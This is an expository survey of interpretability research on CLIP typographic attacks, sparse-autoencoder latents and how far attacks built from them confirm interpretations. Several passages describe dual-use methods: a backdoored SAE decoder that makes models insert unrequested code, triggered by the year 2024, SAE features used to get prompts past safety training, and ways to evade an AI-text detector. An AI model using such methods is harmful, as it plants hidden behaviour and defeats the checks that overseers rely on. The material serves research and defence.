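Because a head's attention to a word doesn't show what the head passes on, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) broke each head's output into latents in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. Their network resembles an SAE but has a separate encoder for every head, so each latent belongs to one head. A shared decoder uses all the latents to predict the attention layer's combined output. They trained these networks on unlabelled ImageNet images for the last fifth of the layers in five CLIP models.

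Two scores identify the heads that carry text. The first, the Clarity Score, measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. If $\mathbf{u}_1, \ldots, \mathbf{u}_N$ are the CLIP embeddings of those images, the score is their average cosine similarity:

$$\text{CS} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \text{sim}(\mathbf{u}_i, \mathbf{u}_j)$$

A latent for Siamese cats scores highly because its images all show similar cats. A latent for writing may respond to a bottle label, a book cover and a watermark, which otherwise have little in common, so it scores low. A head's score is the average of its latents' scores, and the method selects heads that score at least one standard deviation below the average for their layer.

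The second is the normalised Text Attribution Score (nTAS). The researchers add a strip of text at a known place in each image. For every patch $j$, they calculate how much extra attention to it would raise the latent's activation:

$$a_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k a_k g_k\Big)$$

Here $a_j$ is the head's attention to the patch, and $g_j$ is how strongly the patch's content activates the latent. Negative values count as zero. If $T$ is the average over the text patches and $O$ the average over the other patches, then

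$$\text{nTAS} = \frac{T}{T + O}$$

If $T$ were 0.3 and $O$ were 0.1, for example, the score would be 0.75. A score near 1 means the latent depends almost entirely on the text.

Liu and colleagues redirected all of the class token's attention in the selected heads from the picture to the class token itself. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five models. The last column gives accuracy on ImageNet photographs to which an image editor added neon signs, billboards and other realistic text.

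| Method | Clean images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Realistic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Heads chosen by Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Heads chosen by nTAS | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |

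The largest gain was 46.9 points, for ViT-H/14 on the small Disentangling set. The average drop on clean images was about 1 point, but with the Clarity Score it reached 3.3 points in the largest model. Suppressing a head only when its output was unusually large reduced that drop to 0.4 points, but the gain on most of the attacks was somewhat smaller.

As a control, the researchers suppressed 20 random sets of late heads in each model, all the same size as the set chosen by Clarity Score. This comparison is necessary because some random sets raised accuracy under attack by more than 10 points, presumably by happening to include heads that carry text. The chosen heads still beat the best random set in every model, though by only 0.2 points in the largest. On average, random suppression also lowered accuracy on clean images by 4 to 12 points.

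### Whether separate dictionaries are necessary

For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a single dictionary on all the heads of a layer together, with the same number of latents. They measured how well each method's ranking of heads matched the improvement from suppressing each head alone. With nTAS, the shared dictionary did about as well as the separate ones, with rank correlations of 0.576 and 0.569 for ViT-B/16, and 0.340 and 0.350 for ViT-H/14. Suppressing the heads chosen with the shared dictionary raised accuracy by about 2 points more than suppressing those chosen with the separate ones.

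The shared dictionary did much worse with the Clarity Score. Its correlation was 0.494 instead of 0.712 in ViT-B/16, and 0.116 instead of 0.404 in ViT-H/14. This is partly because latents in a shared dictionary usually draw on many heads, so assigning each latent to one head is close to arbitrary, and a head's Clarity Score means little.

A simpler method that uses gradients and no dictionary reached correlations of 0.654 and 0.403, higher than nTAS did with either kind of dictionary. So a researcher who only wants to find the heads doesn't need to train a dictionary. Separate dictionaries are more useful for describing what a head passes on, and for finding text heads without adding text to the images.

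The descriptions need some correction, because scrambled letter shapes produced almost the same nTAS ranking as real words in ViT-B/16 (correlation 0.978) and a similar one in ViT-H/14 (0.794). The scores therefore identify heads that respond to anything resembling writing, whether or not it forms a word. The loss of word recognition in "Dyslexify" suggests that those heads can still pass on which word it is.

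In ViT-B/16, a blank strip at the edge of the image predicted the heads' effects nearly as well as text did (a correlation of about 0.55, compared with 0.57). Some of that model's supposed text heads may therefore attend to borders rather than to text. In ViT-H/14, strips without text predicted the effects poorly, so the description "text heads" fits the larger model better.

If many of the images used for scoring contain the same few words, CLIP places them close together because of the words, and the Clarity Score can't distinguish text latents from object latents. With five repeated words, the score became useless for ViT-H/14. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, an image model trained without text, solved the problem.

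### Neurons and heads

Goh and colleagues blamed neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet for typographic attacks, while the later studies of vision transformers blamed attention heads. The two explanations may seem to compete because both kinds of CLIP are vulnerable to these attacks.

Some of the difference comes from the architecture. Convolutional layers combine neighbouring parts of an image step by step, so a ResNet can assemble letters into a word without the attention heads that a vision transformer needs. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) found that architecture also affects which layers are most sensitive to the removal of text information in models that combine an image encoder with a language model. The most sensitive layers were about halfway through Qwen3-VL-4B, which feeds visual information into several layers of its language model, and early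 in Phi-4 and InternVL3.5, which feed it in only at the start.

The accounts also describe different stages. In a vision transformer, earlier layers have to recognise the letters in the patches, attention heads carry the result to the class token, and the final layers combine it with everything else. Hufe and colleagues and Liu and colleagues studied the second step, and Joseph and colleagues studied the last. The finance neuron is near the end of its network, so its closest counterpart in a vision transformer would be a late neuron or latent. Finding text heads therefore isn't evidence against the finance neuron account.

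Researchers disagree about whether a word and a picture of the same thing act through the same units. The "forget to spell" projection suggested that the units are at least partly separate. These ablations also suggest this, because they reduce performance on clean images only slightly.

But these methods are poor at finding units that respond to both a word and a picture of what it names. Suppose an SAE latent responds to pizzas and to the word "pizza", and the word raises its activation by 20. If the attacks use 100 different words equally often, the average rise is 0.2, far below the threshold of 1 that Joseph and colleagues used. The Clarity Score would probably miss such a latent too, because pictures of pizzas are similar to one another. The studies therefore provide good evidence about general text components but little about multimodal ones. A fairer test would select latents that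 respond to both the word and the picture, ablate them during attacks with that word, and compare the recovery with the recovery from ablating general text latents.

### Routes that remain

Shared units are one possible reason ablation recovers only part of the accuracy. Another is that the method in "Dyslexify" stops selecting heads to ablate before clean accuracy falls too far, so it can leave a head active that carries both text and important information about objects.

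Information about text can also spread to other parts of the image before it reaches the class token. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) studies a few neurons that create tokens with unusually large values, mostly in plain background areas. These tokens lose the content of their own patch and hold information about the whole image instead. If that information includes a written word, a head could pick up the word from one of these tokens. The attention score in "Dyslexify" and nTAS would both miss that head, because they test for a connection to the patches where the word appears.

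Jiang and colleagues used the same neurons to stop typographic attacks by moving the large values onto the patches with text. This lowered the attack success rate on RTA-100 from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as covering the text in the image (7.6%). Removing the text information near its source therefore blocks nearly all of the attack. The change worked because it overwrote what the text patches contained. Nothing suggests that these neurons detect text or carry it to the answer, so stopping an attack by changing a component does not show that the component normally contributes to the attack.

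A route can also run through so many heads that no small group accounts for it. In Qwen3-VL-4B, Steinberg and Gal ablated the 93 heads, out of 720, that attended most selectively to text. Accuracy at reading text fell by 8.2 points, compared with 2.1 for random heads. They also compared activations on images with and without their text, and found the main directions along which the activations differed. Removing these directions at the most sensitive layer lowered reading accuracy by 69.6 points. Removing a direction blocks the information regardless of which heads put it there, so it can block routes that ablating selected heads would miss. It is also less selective, since removing five directions at that layer lowered accuracy on general questions about pictures by 13 points.

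When a model passes every patch to a language model, the text has still more routes, because it doesn't have to go through a class token. Hufe and colleagues warned that this might limit their defence, and Liu and colleagues found only small effects when they ablated text heads in such models. On the easiest set of attacks, accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.8% in Qwen3-VL 8B and didn't meaningfully change in InternVL3.5 8B. In Gemma 3 12B, ablating random heads worked as well as ablating the selected ones on the easy and medium attacks, so the gains there are little evidence that the selected heads carry the text.

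## Text built from sparse autoencoder features, and text that misleads them

To run the same kind of test on a language model, a researcher can write text that should activate one of its SAE latents and see whether the model's answer changes. Published evidence from such tests is thin. Most studies check either whether a description predicts which new texts will activate a latent or whether a latent affects an answer, but few check both. In a reverse test, a small edit to the text changes the latents, while broad properties of the text can still be read from the model's own activations.

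### How text differs from images

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. An optimiser can change a pixel's brightness slightly, but it has to replace a token with a different one, such as "doctor" with "nurse". The gradient still gives an estimate of how a replacement would affect the model. Because the change is large, the estimate can be badly wrong, so a program has to test the most promising candidates. *HotFlip* (2017) presents an early method of this kind, which fools a text classifier by changing single characters. Like the pixel perturbations, it needs no description of what any unit does.

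The number of units is also much larger. Some SAEs for a single layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, have about a million latents. Descriptions for that many latents usually come from automatic labelling. An attack can then fail because the description is wrong, because the latent misses some of the texts it should respond to, or because it has little effect on the answer.

### The test on a harmless task

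Sentiment, topic and profession classification suit this test because a wrong answer does no harm and the right one is usually known. The full procedure would be:

1. Find latents that contribute to one of the answers, for example by ablating them and measuring how its score changes.
2. Choose a latent with a clear description, and write text that should activate it without changing the correct answer.
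3. Insert the text into examples that the model classifies correctly.
4. Record both the latent's activation and the model's answer.
5. Repeat the test with the latent ablated, and again with control text written by someone who hasn't seen the description.

Suppose a classifier predicts occupations from short biographies, and a latent described as "feminine pronouns" raises the score for "nurse". Changing "he" to "she" in a surgeon's biography should activate the latent and raise the score for "nurse", although the person is still a surgeon. If the answer changes but the latent does not activate, something else caused the error.

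Sentiment is trickier, because most words that push a model towards "positive" really are evidence of a positive review. If someone adds "the food was delicious" to a hostile restaurant review and the answer changes, the model may be right. A better choice would be a latent for something irrelevant, such as the names of Italian cities, that happens to raise the "positive" score. (When Mu and Andreas added "nobody" to a sentence, they had to work out the new correct answer before they could call the model wrong.)

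### Writing new text from a description

A language model can write the test sentences as well as the descriptions. *SAEExplainer* (2026), for example, prompts a model for varied, natural sentences of 15 to 30 words that clearly match a latent's description. Studies differ in what they count as success. Gur-Arieh and colleagues require only that the sentences activate the latent more, on average, than neutral sentences do. In *SAGE* (2025), a sentence succeeds if the latent's activation exceeds half of its highest activation in ten known examples.

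These criteria can lead to very different conclusions. In an invented example, a latent's highest known activation is 10, neutral sentences give 0, and five sentences written from the description give 3, 3, 3, 3 and 6. The description passes the comparison of averages, and every sentence activates the latent, but the score under the stricter rule is 20%. None of these criteria measures the activation needed to change the model's answer, which is what matters for an attack.

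Descriptions that are too broad do badly on such tests because they produce text that the latent doesn't respond to. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) points out that slightly narrow descriptions do well. A narrow description is also enough for an attacker, who needs only some text that activates the latent, but it leaves out part of what the latent responds to.

When a sentence written from a latent's description fails to activate the latent, the problem may be the description or the latent itself. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated the two by testing latents without descriptions. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a latent, asked it for ten similar ones, and measured what share of the new texts activated the latent at all. They call this share the latent's sensitivity.

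Most latents responded well to the new texts, but some that looked easy to interpret did not. In an SAE with a million latents, 1,347 of those tested had an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (about 6%) responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. People compared 62 of the failed texts with real activating examples without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed texts and 83% of the real ones "indistinguishable" from the latent's other examples, so poor generated texts don't explain the failures.

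One known cause is feature absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a more general one on some inputs. A latent for mathematics may not activate on algebra because another latent activates instead. An attacker who reads the description "mathematics" and writes about algebra would then fail to activate the latent, even though the description fits every text that does activate it. Larger SAEs have more latents that could absorb parts of general ones, and average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million.

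These averages probably make the latents look better than they are. Tian and colleagues left out rare latents and those that often stopped responding when the example was cut short, which excluded 79% of latents in the largest SAEs. In their early trials, new texts were less likely to work when the prompt included an automatic description as well as the examples, because the descriptions were sometimes too general. An attacker would therefore benefit from reading the examples as well as the description.

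### Latents described as "reasoning"

Abstract descriptions need stricter tests, because a latent can respond to something simpler that usually accompanies the concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested latents that respond more to step-by-step reasoning than to other text. Earlier studies had interpreted such latents as representing reasoning itself, but a latent that responds to words common in written reasoning, such as "wait" and "but", would show the same difference.

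The researchers took the 100 latents with the largest difference in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each latent, they found the words and short phrases that activated it most, and inserted a few of them into text without any reasoning. They measured the effect as

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{injected}} - \bar{a}_{\text{original}}}{s}$$

where each $\bar{a}$ is an average activation and $s$ is the standard deviation within the two groups. A value of 0.8 or more counted as a large effect.

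Between 45% and 90% of the latents, depending on the combination, activated after such insertions. Ma and colleagues classified each latent by whichever insertion method worked best, which makes a positive result somewhat more likely. Still, "reasoning" is a poor description of a latent that responds to three stray words in a text with no reasoning.

For the remaining latents, a language model wrote text that activated them but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning so that they stopped responding. No latent passed all the tests. This standard is very strict, since a determined search might find exceptions to many reasonable descriptions. It would help to know how many latents with simple descriptions, such as "dogs", would pass the same tests.

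Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this problem. Training an SAE penalises activity, so the SAE tends to keep a strong signal in one direction and lose a signal spread thinly over many. Suppose the word "wait" adds a strength of 3 along one direction, while the reasoning adds 0.3 along each of 100 others. Both signals have the same total length, because $\sqrt{100 \times 0.3^2} = 3$. If the penalty subtracts 0.5 from every strength and sets anything below that to zero, the "wait" signal keeps 2.5 and the reasoning signal disappears. (The numbers are invented, and the theory covers only an idealised SAE.)

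An attack built on the description "reasoning" might add a careful logical argument and fail to activate the latent, while one built on "the word 'wait'" would activate it. Neither attack would necessarily affect the model's answer. When the researchers raised the activations of some of the latents, the model's results on the benchmarks they tried hardly changed.

### Searching for fluent text

Feature visualisation for text has to search through tokens. Earlier attempts optimised the numerical vectors that represent tokens and then replaced each vector with the nearest real token, but the resulting text often activated the unit only weakly. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, searched among real tokens from the start. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), looks for a text $t$ of $n$ tokens that maximises

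$$f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i$$

Here $f(t)$ is the unit's activation, and $p_i$ is the probability that a language model gives to token $i$ after the tokens before it. The second part favours natural text, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. The search works as follows:

1. Start with eight random texts of 12 tokens, each with its own value of $\lambda$.
2. Use the gradient to list the 512 most promising replacements at each position.
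3. Make 32 copies of each text, changing one token in each copy.
4. Run the model on all the copies and keep the best one for each value of $\lambda$.
5. Repeat from step 2, 300 times in all.

Because each text has a different $\lambda$, the result is a range from fairly natural text to gibberish that activates the unit more strongly.

Thompson and colleagues looked most closely at a neuron in the language model Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e." Their search showed that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", and that combined phrases such as "ie example, if" activate it strongly. The search produced text about as fluent as ordinary text, with activations 1 to 1.5 higher than those of the strongest examples from a dataset of 500 million tokens. Few people would think to write "ie example, if", and the dataset is unlikely to contain it.

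However, the description "phrases about examples" fits only activations above about 5, and many unrelated texts also activated the neuron up to that level. If an attack needed an activation of only 3, control text unrelated to examples might work too, and the attack's success would be weak evidence for the description. The search is also unreliable, since the highest activation it reached varied from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 runs.

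EPO can also find text that aligns the model's activations with a random direction. A strong response to optimised text therefore doesn't show that a unit represents anything meaningful. As with feature visualisation for images, optimised text is more useful for finding a description of a unit than for confirming one.

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) applied EPO to 205 SAE latents and added two ways to make its output more natural. The better one keeps the tokens that activate the latent most and has a second language model fill in the rest. For comparison, they gave GPT-4o each latent's automatic description and strongest known examples, and asked it to write text that would activate the latent strongly.

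When only reasonably fluent text was counted, the improved search produced higher activations than GPT-4o on 98.6% of the latents, and higher activations than the strongest known examples on 96.9%. GPT-4o beat those examples on only 17.3%. These figures compare only the highest activations, so they don't show that GPT-4o's text usually failed. A weaker activation might be enough to change an answer. The search also has the advantage of measuring the latent after every edit.

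Some failures did come from the description. One latent responds mostly to the number "1", but its published description led GPT-4o to write about something else. Another latent seemed, from its known examples, to respond to recent celebrities, but the search got stronger responses with famous people from the past.

Graham and colleagues also changed a model's next-word predictions, but without using latents. Each task was a short story with one editable sentence, and the aim was to make a chosen word more likely at the end. In one story, economists judge a politician's healthcare plan, and the search had to make "rash" more likely than "sound". It inserted "shingles" and other medical words, which favour "rash" in the sense of a skin condition. The weakness is real and a person can understand it, but the search found it by optimising the output directly. A latent-based attack on the same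 story should beat this kind of search, or at least find errors it misses, before anyone credits the latents with finding the weakness.

### Latents that affect a classifier's answer

Work on biased classifiers gives the clearest evidence about how latents contribute to a model's answers. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced SHIFT, a method in which a person inspects the latents that contribute to a classifier's answers and ablates those that seem irrelevant to the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a classifier meant to tell doctors from nurses may rely on gender, and that removing latents that detect feminine pronouns reduces this reliance. Marks and colleagues found that such ablations helped the classifier generalise.

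This is a fair test of the descriptions if the person chooses the latents without seeing how each ablation affects accuracy. The description "feminine pronouns" then implies that the classifier will depend less on gender without the latent, which could turn out to be wrong. But ablation doesn't show how the latent responds to new text. Showing that would take a test like the pronoun swap in the surgeon's biography.

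*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports a later version of this experiment with a different type of SAE. In the training data, gender predicted profession perfectly, so the classifier could use either one to get the right answer. On balanced test data, the repaired classifier's answers matched the person's profession 88.5% of the time and their gender 54.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a classifier that does not use gender. However, a program chose the latents by measuring their effect on the balanced data, so nobody had to read their descriptions. The result shows that the SAE has latents through which gender affects the answer, but not that anyone could have found them from their descriptions.

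More recent measurements suggest that such repairs often work less well. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ordinary SAEs from three language models on biographies and product reviews as a baseline for its main experiment. Ablating 20 latents recovered between 6.5% and 36.5% of the accuracy that a classifier had lost by relying on a misleading feature. The comparison is rough because the 2024 study could ablate up to 200 latents, but the results varied too much between SAEs to rely on one good result.

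*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) combines the contributions of autoencoder latents with checked descriptions of them to tell AI-generated text from human writing. The researchers labelled the latents automatically, kept only those whose predicted and real activations on 50 documents had a rank correlation of at least 0.7, and trained a linear classifier on them. The table shows F1 scores, in percent, for this classifier and others.

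| Classifier | Data like the training data | COLING test set | RAID test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B fine-tuned as a detector | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Grammar and style features | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| Described latents of the fine-tuned detector | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
| Described latents of the original Gemma 2 2B | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |

The fine-tuned detector's latents reproduced both its strong result on familiar data and its weak result on the COLING test set, which suggests that they capture much of what the detector relies on. The original model's latents worked better on unfamiliar text, but they explain a new classifier rather than the existing detector.

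In this design, an attacker could read each latent's weight directly. The classifier uses only each latent's highest activation in the document, so adding one sentence can activate a latent, but deactivating one would mean rewriting every passage that activates it. An attacker who wants AI-generated text to pass as human would find it easier to add a sentence that activates a latent that counts towards "human" than to remove every sign of AI. The descriptions of the latents have passed a test on existing documents, and the success rate of such sentences would show whether the descriptions also hold for newly written text.

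### Small edits that change the latents

In the attacks so far, a latent was supposed to help change the answer. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to change the latents without changing what the model represents. They replaced or added a single token, using a gradient-guided search to choose it. To measure the change, they compared the $k$ most active latents for two texts:

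$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|I_1 \cap I_2|}{k}$$

where $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the two sets of latents.

Changing one token could nearly double a text's overlap with an unrelated text, and a change chosen to reduce overlap with the original text could bring it down to between 20% and 30%. The researchers also tried to switch individual latents on or off. They succeeded with over 60% of the latents they selected, and with about 90% when switching them off. The latents that were least active to begin with were an exception, probably because many of them never respond to anything. The main results come from a dataset of harmful requests, but the trends were similar for news headlines, sentiment and texts about art or science.

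The researchers trained linear probes on the model's activations to check whether the model still represented the original topic. The table shows how much the probes' miss rate rose after the edits, in percentage points, for the three harmless datasets.

| What the probe detects | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business news | +1.8 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Positive sentiment | +4.5 | +1.5 | +2.3 |
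| Art or humanities | +1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The broad topic was still easy to read from the model's activations when many of the latents had changed. But a probe for business news can't show that everything else stayed the same. Changing "oil" to "wheat" in a headline keeps the topic as business, yet many latents should change. The probes also don't measure the model's own answers. Li and colleagues read the model's summaries of some edited texts and found that the inserted token rarely appeared in them, though the summaries sometimes differed.

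Their synonym test helps separate ordinary sensitivity from the effect of the search. Replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap by roughly 30%, a large drop for a change that hardly affects the meaning, but it never switched the selected latents on or off. The set of top latents is therefore unstable even in ordinary use, while a single latent is much harder to change by accident.

Part of the instability may come from how SAEs decide which latents are active. The latents can change only if the model's activations do, but a small change can be enough. Many of the SAEs in this study set a latent to zero when its input is below a threshold and otherwise leave the value unchanged. If the threshold is 1.00, a fall in the input from 1.05 to 0.95 drops the latent's activation from 1.05 to 0. The information is still in the model, but the latent's input is now below the threshold.

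An inactive latent is therefore weak evidence that a model has missed a concept, especially if someone had a reason to hide the concept. The researchers also switched off latents that had clear, consistent descriptions, on texts that normally activate them strongly. This is evidence against claims that a latent detects its concept in all inputs, though its description can still be a good guide to ordinary text. In a designed attack, recording only one latent could give the wrong explanation, because the concept may have affected the answer through activity that the latent no longer registers.

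### When the SAE becomes part of the model

Researchers often use an SAE only to read a model's activations, which leaves the model unchanged. To ablate or increase a latent, they may insert the SAE into the model, so that later layers receive the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. Any change in the model's answer could then come from inserting the SAE.

Some researchers have used SAE features to get prompts past a model's safety training, but inserting an SAE into a model can also make attacks less successful. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026), inserting an SAE reduced the median success rate of one kind of optimised attack from 55.0% to about 19% across six models. The success rate depended heavily on the number of active latents. In Gemma 2 9B, attacks made for the original model worked 0.9% of the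 time with about 11 active latents and 21.2% of the time with about 310.

One explanation is that the attacks depend on parts of the activations that the reconstruction leaves out, and that an SAE with fewer active latents leaves out more. If so, the latents don't include everything that affects the model's behaviour, and describing all of them wouldn't fully account for the model. But optimised text is fragile, and almost any disturbance might weaken its effect. Adding random noise as large as the reconstruction error would be a good comparison.

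Inserting even an ordinary SAE can greatly reduce a model's performance. In the baseline tests by Ahlers and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B solved 67.6% of a set of programming tasks alone, but a median of only 20.1% across layers with an unmodified SAE inserted. The researchers took these SAEs from the base version of the model and used them in its chat version, which may explain some of the loss. An ablation should be compared with the same model with the SAE inserted and nothing ablated, or the damage from the SAE itself will look like an effect of ablating the latent.

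The main experiment showed that somebody can plant a fault in the SAE. Ahlers and colleagues left the language model and the SAE's encoder unchanged and retrained the decoder, which turns latents back into activations. First, they prompted the ordinary model to solve programming tasks and add a line that prints "Hello World". Then they trained the decoder so that the model with the SAE inserted would produce the same answers without being prompted for the extra line. They needed only 25 tasks for training.

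With the altered SAEs, the median rate across layers at which the models added the line to answers on new tasks was 92.4% for Gemma 3 4B, 87.8% for Qwen3 1.7B and 88.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. With the original SAEs, the models never added it. Given the same activation vector, the altered SAE activates the same latents as the original, with the same values. Tests of whether descriptions predict activations use only the encoder, so they would all give the same result for both SAEs.

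Results on several tests that involve the decoder also changed little. In the nine altered SAEs examined, reconstruction error rose by at most 4.2%, and the results of ablating latents to remove misleading features stayed close to the originals. One of the Qwen SAEs was clearly damaged, and its score for how well the model predicts text with the SAE inserted fell from 76.8% to 60.5%. A user would notice the drop only by comparing the altered SAE with the original, whose score was already poor.

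The attack deliberately separates the claim about what a latent detects from the claim about what it contributes. The encoder determines what a latent responds to, and the decoder determines how it affects the model. A description such as "Python functions" can remain correct while the latent's decoder direction now also favours an unwanted line of code. The unwanted behaviour may not depend on particular latents, because the researchers also retrained a constant that the decoder adds to every output. Restoring that constant to its original value would show how much of the effect comes from the latents.

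Ahlers and colleagues also trained SAEs to add the line only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. At one layer of Gemma 3, the model added the line for 2024 and omitted it for 2023 on 98.6% of tasks, but at another layer it did so on only 7.9%. A researcher who found that "2024" triggers the extra line might wrongly attribute this to a feature of the language model. Running the same prompts without the SAE would reveal the mistake, because the line would no longer appear.

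## How strongly a successful attack supports an interpretation

A successful attack supports an interpretation only if the attack would have been less likely to succeed had the interpretation been wrong. Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. If $I$ stands for "the interpretation is right" and $S$ for "the attack succeeds", then

$$\frac{P(I \mid S)}{P(\text{not } I \mid S)} = \frac{P(I)}{P(\text{not } I)} \times \frac{P(S \mid I)}{P(S \mid \text{not } I)}$$

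The left side is the odds that the interpretation is right after the attack succeeds, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before the attack. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how far the success should move somebody's opinion. For example, if an attack succeeds with probability 0.6 when the interpretation is right and 0.3 when it is wrong, one success doubles the odds that the interpretation is right. Someone who had given the interpretation a probability of 50% should now give it about 67%, and someone who had given it 10% should now give it about 18%.

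How much a success supports an interpretation depends as much on the 0.3, which covers every other way the attack could have worked, as on the 0.6, which researchers naturally focus on. A specific and surprising prediction, such as "clean room" for an igloo in a corridor, lowers the 0.3.

### Other ways to get the same result

**The added content may resemble the target class.** The military vehicle that a classifier labelled "amphibian" is probably an example. When Casper and colleagues pasted a bee into photographs of traffic lights, the network's answer moved towards "fly", but they didn't claim that these images were necessarily adversarial, presumably because a bee looks like a fly. To check for resemblance, a researcher can show the model the added content alone, and paste real pictures of the target class into the same photographs at the same size. If the real pictures barely change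 the model's answer, resemblance is a poor explanation for a strong attack.

Dollar signs activate CLIP's finance neuron, but nobody has shown that this neuron caused CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank. Other units may have caused it. One could test this by repeating the attack with the neuron ablated, or by running CLIP on the unaltered photograph with the neuron set to the activation it had during the attack. Huang, Geiger and colleagues use the second kind of intervention, which they call an interchange intervention, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023).

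The two checks can lead to different conclusions. In an invented example, "dog" leads "piggy bank" by 4 points, and dollar signs add 3 points to "piggy bank" through the finance neuron and 2 through other units. With the neuron ablated, the dollar signs add only 2 points and the model answers "dog", so the attack depends on the neuron. But copying the neuron's activation into the clean photograph adds only 3 points, and the answer is still "dog". If each route added 5 points instead, ablating the neuron wouldn't stop the attack, but copying its activation would be enough to change the answer. A researcher who reports only one of the checks could therefore make the neuron look irrelevant or solely responsible.

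**An attack may succeed because of a pattern that nobody noticed.** This is a serious worry when an optimiser made the content, but natural photographs have unnoticed patterns too, such as the dark casing of a traffic light. Researchers can check for this by choosing, before they run the model, many different examples of the named object and some things that share only its suspected pattern. If 20 traffic lights work and 20 sets of coloured balls don't, the description "coloured balls" is wrong even though it led to a working attack.

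**The idea for an attack may have come from common knowledge of the training data.** Mu and Andreas added "nobody" to a sentence because of a neuron, but word counts from the dataset would have suggested the same edit. One can test for this by giving the same target and number of attempts to people who know the dataset but haven't seen the neuron.

Researchers can credit an interpretability method with information they could have got just by prompting the model. *Pando* (2026) calls this an "elicitation confounder". Its benchmark controls whether models explain their own behaviour faithfully, unfaithfully or not at all. It then scores interpretability methods by how much they improve predictions of new behaviour, compared with methods that use only the model's inputs and outputs.

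*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reports another source of outside knowledge. The team built an agent from the language model Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what the parts of smaller language models do, and compared its explanations with those that human researchers had published for six tasks. The agent seemed to do well, but Claude showed signs of having memorised the published findings for at least one task, and it could guess others from superficial cues. The agent also did no better than a version that received a fixed set of results and couldn't design its own experiments.

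An attack designed by a language model may also succeed because of the model's training data rather than the interpretation it was given. The attack that used dollar signs to make CLIP label a photo as a piggy bank has been public since 2021, so a current language model asked to fool CLIP might suggest dollar signs without a description of the neuron. Renaming the neuron wouldn't prevent this. A better control would be to ask the model for attacks on the same class without giving it a description, or to use a newly trained network that nobody has written about.

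No single control covers all four possibilities, and a result can look much more impressive against one control than against another. Gandelsman and colleagues' images of dogs fooled CLIP about 76 times as often as images based on random neurons, but less than four times as often as images based on the neurons' indirect effects.

### Counting the attempts

Selection can destroy the value of a success even when the attack itself is sound. Suppose, as before, that each attempt succeeds with probability 0.6 if the interpretation is right and 0.3 if it is wrong, but that the researcher makes ten independent attempts and publishes one that worked. The chance of having at least one success to publish is

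$$1 - 0.4^{10} \approx 0.9999$$

if the interpretation is right, and

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$$

if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is now 1.03 instead of 2, so a reader who started at 50% should move to about 51%. The published picture looks the same in both cases.

Reporting all ten attempts brings the evidence back. With $k$ successes, the likelihood ratio is

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.3}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{0.4}{0.7}\right)^{10-k}$$

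| Successes in ten reported attempts | What they favour |
|---|---|
| 1 | the interpretation is wrong, by about 77 to 1 |
| 3 | the interpretation is wrong, by about 6 to 1 |
| 5 | the interpretation is right, by about 2 to 1 |
| 6 | the interpretation is right, by about 7 to 1 |
| 8 | the interpretation is right, by about 84 to 1 |

So a single success that seems to support an interpretation can be strong evidence against it once the nine failures are known.

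The number ten is realistic, since Casper and colleagues allowed themselves that many natural patches for most of their attacks.

The formula holds only if the attempts are independent, and they often aren't. Ten photographs of similar corridors with the same igloo are closer to one test than to ten, because anything unusual about that igloo affects them all. Varying the object, the photograph and the neuron gives more information than repeating one edit.

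Researchers who select an attack from many candidates should test it on new photographs to check that it didn't succeed on the original ones by luck. This test doesn't rule out the other explanations, because an object that succeeded by resembling the target class will also succeed on the new photographs.

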